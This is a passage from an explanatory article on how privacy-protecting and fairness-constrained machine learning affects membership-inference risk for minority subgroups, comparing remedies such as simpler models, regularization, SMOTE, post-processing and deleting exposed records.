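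The loss of accuracy is clear, but the loss of privacy may not be real. The paper records only whether the risk was within 0.02 of 0.5, and it uses an attack that overstates the risk for small subgroups. With 340 members and 340 non-members, chance alone would produce a risk of about 0.524, just outside that range. The results for white defendants with no new arrest also look like noise. Their risk was outside the range with all five methods at ε = 3 but inside it at ε = 5, where the guarantee is weaker. The ε = 3 result contradicts the paper's statement that every other subgroup stayed protected.

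### Other ways to lower the risk

Simpler models can reduce the privacy risk with little loss of accuracy on new records when the extra complexity mainly leads to memorization of the training data. In Chang and Shokri's law school experiments, decision trees of depth 5 trained without a fairness constraint posed much less risk to students who failed than trees of depth 10 did, and were about as good at recognizing failing students who were not in the training data. With a fairness constraint, however, the shallower trees were much worse at recognizing new non-white students who failed.

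Regularization and early stopping also make it harder for a model to fit individual records, and they can make fairness penalties effective in large networks. Neither method guarantees privacy, and average privacy can improve while a few people become more exposed, as Rezaei and colleagues found with one defence based on regularization.

Collecting more data from the minority is the only one of these defences that directly addresses the cause of the problem, because it reduces each person's influence on the model and provides more examples from which to learn a general rule. However, the most exposed people may benefit less than average, and collecting the records creates the risks of holding demographic data.

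SMOTE, which creates synthetic minority records by interpolating between real ones, is a poor choice for differentially private training. In an example from Rosenblatt and colleagues with 25 features, adding one SMOTE record per minority record raises ε from a nominal 1 to about 213, a much weaker privacy guarantee. They recommend training a differentially private generator first and drawing as many minority records from it as needed, since drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee. In their tests on datasets with rare labels, an ordinary boosted-tree model trained on such data performed best on average. Private logistic regression did better with class weights than without them, and a private neural network did poorly. They did not test demographic groups, and Suleymanov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private synthetic data often made models less fair to minorities.

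Post-processing often lowers the measured risk only by making predictions less informative. It also leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker who obtains the original scores can still exploit whatever the model memorized.

A developer might instead use an attack to find the most exposed records and delete them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. When they removed the most vulnerable records and retrained the model, previously safe records became vulnerable to the same attack. This can happen in a decision tree, for example, when three unusual people share a leaf. Each has a weight of one third in the leaf's prediction, and deleting one raises the weight of each of the other two to one half. In a small subgroup, deletion also removes some of the few examples the model could learn from.
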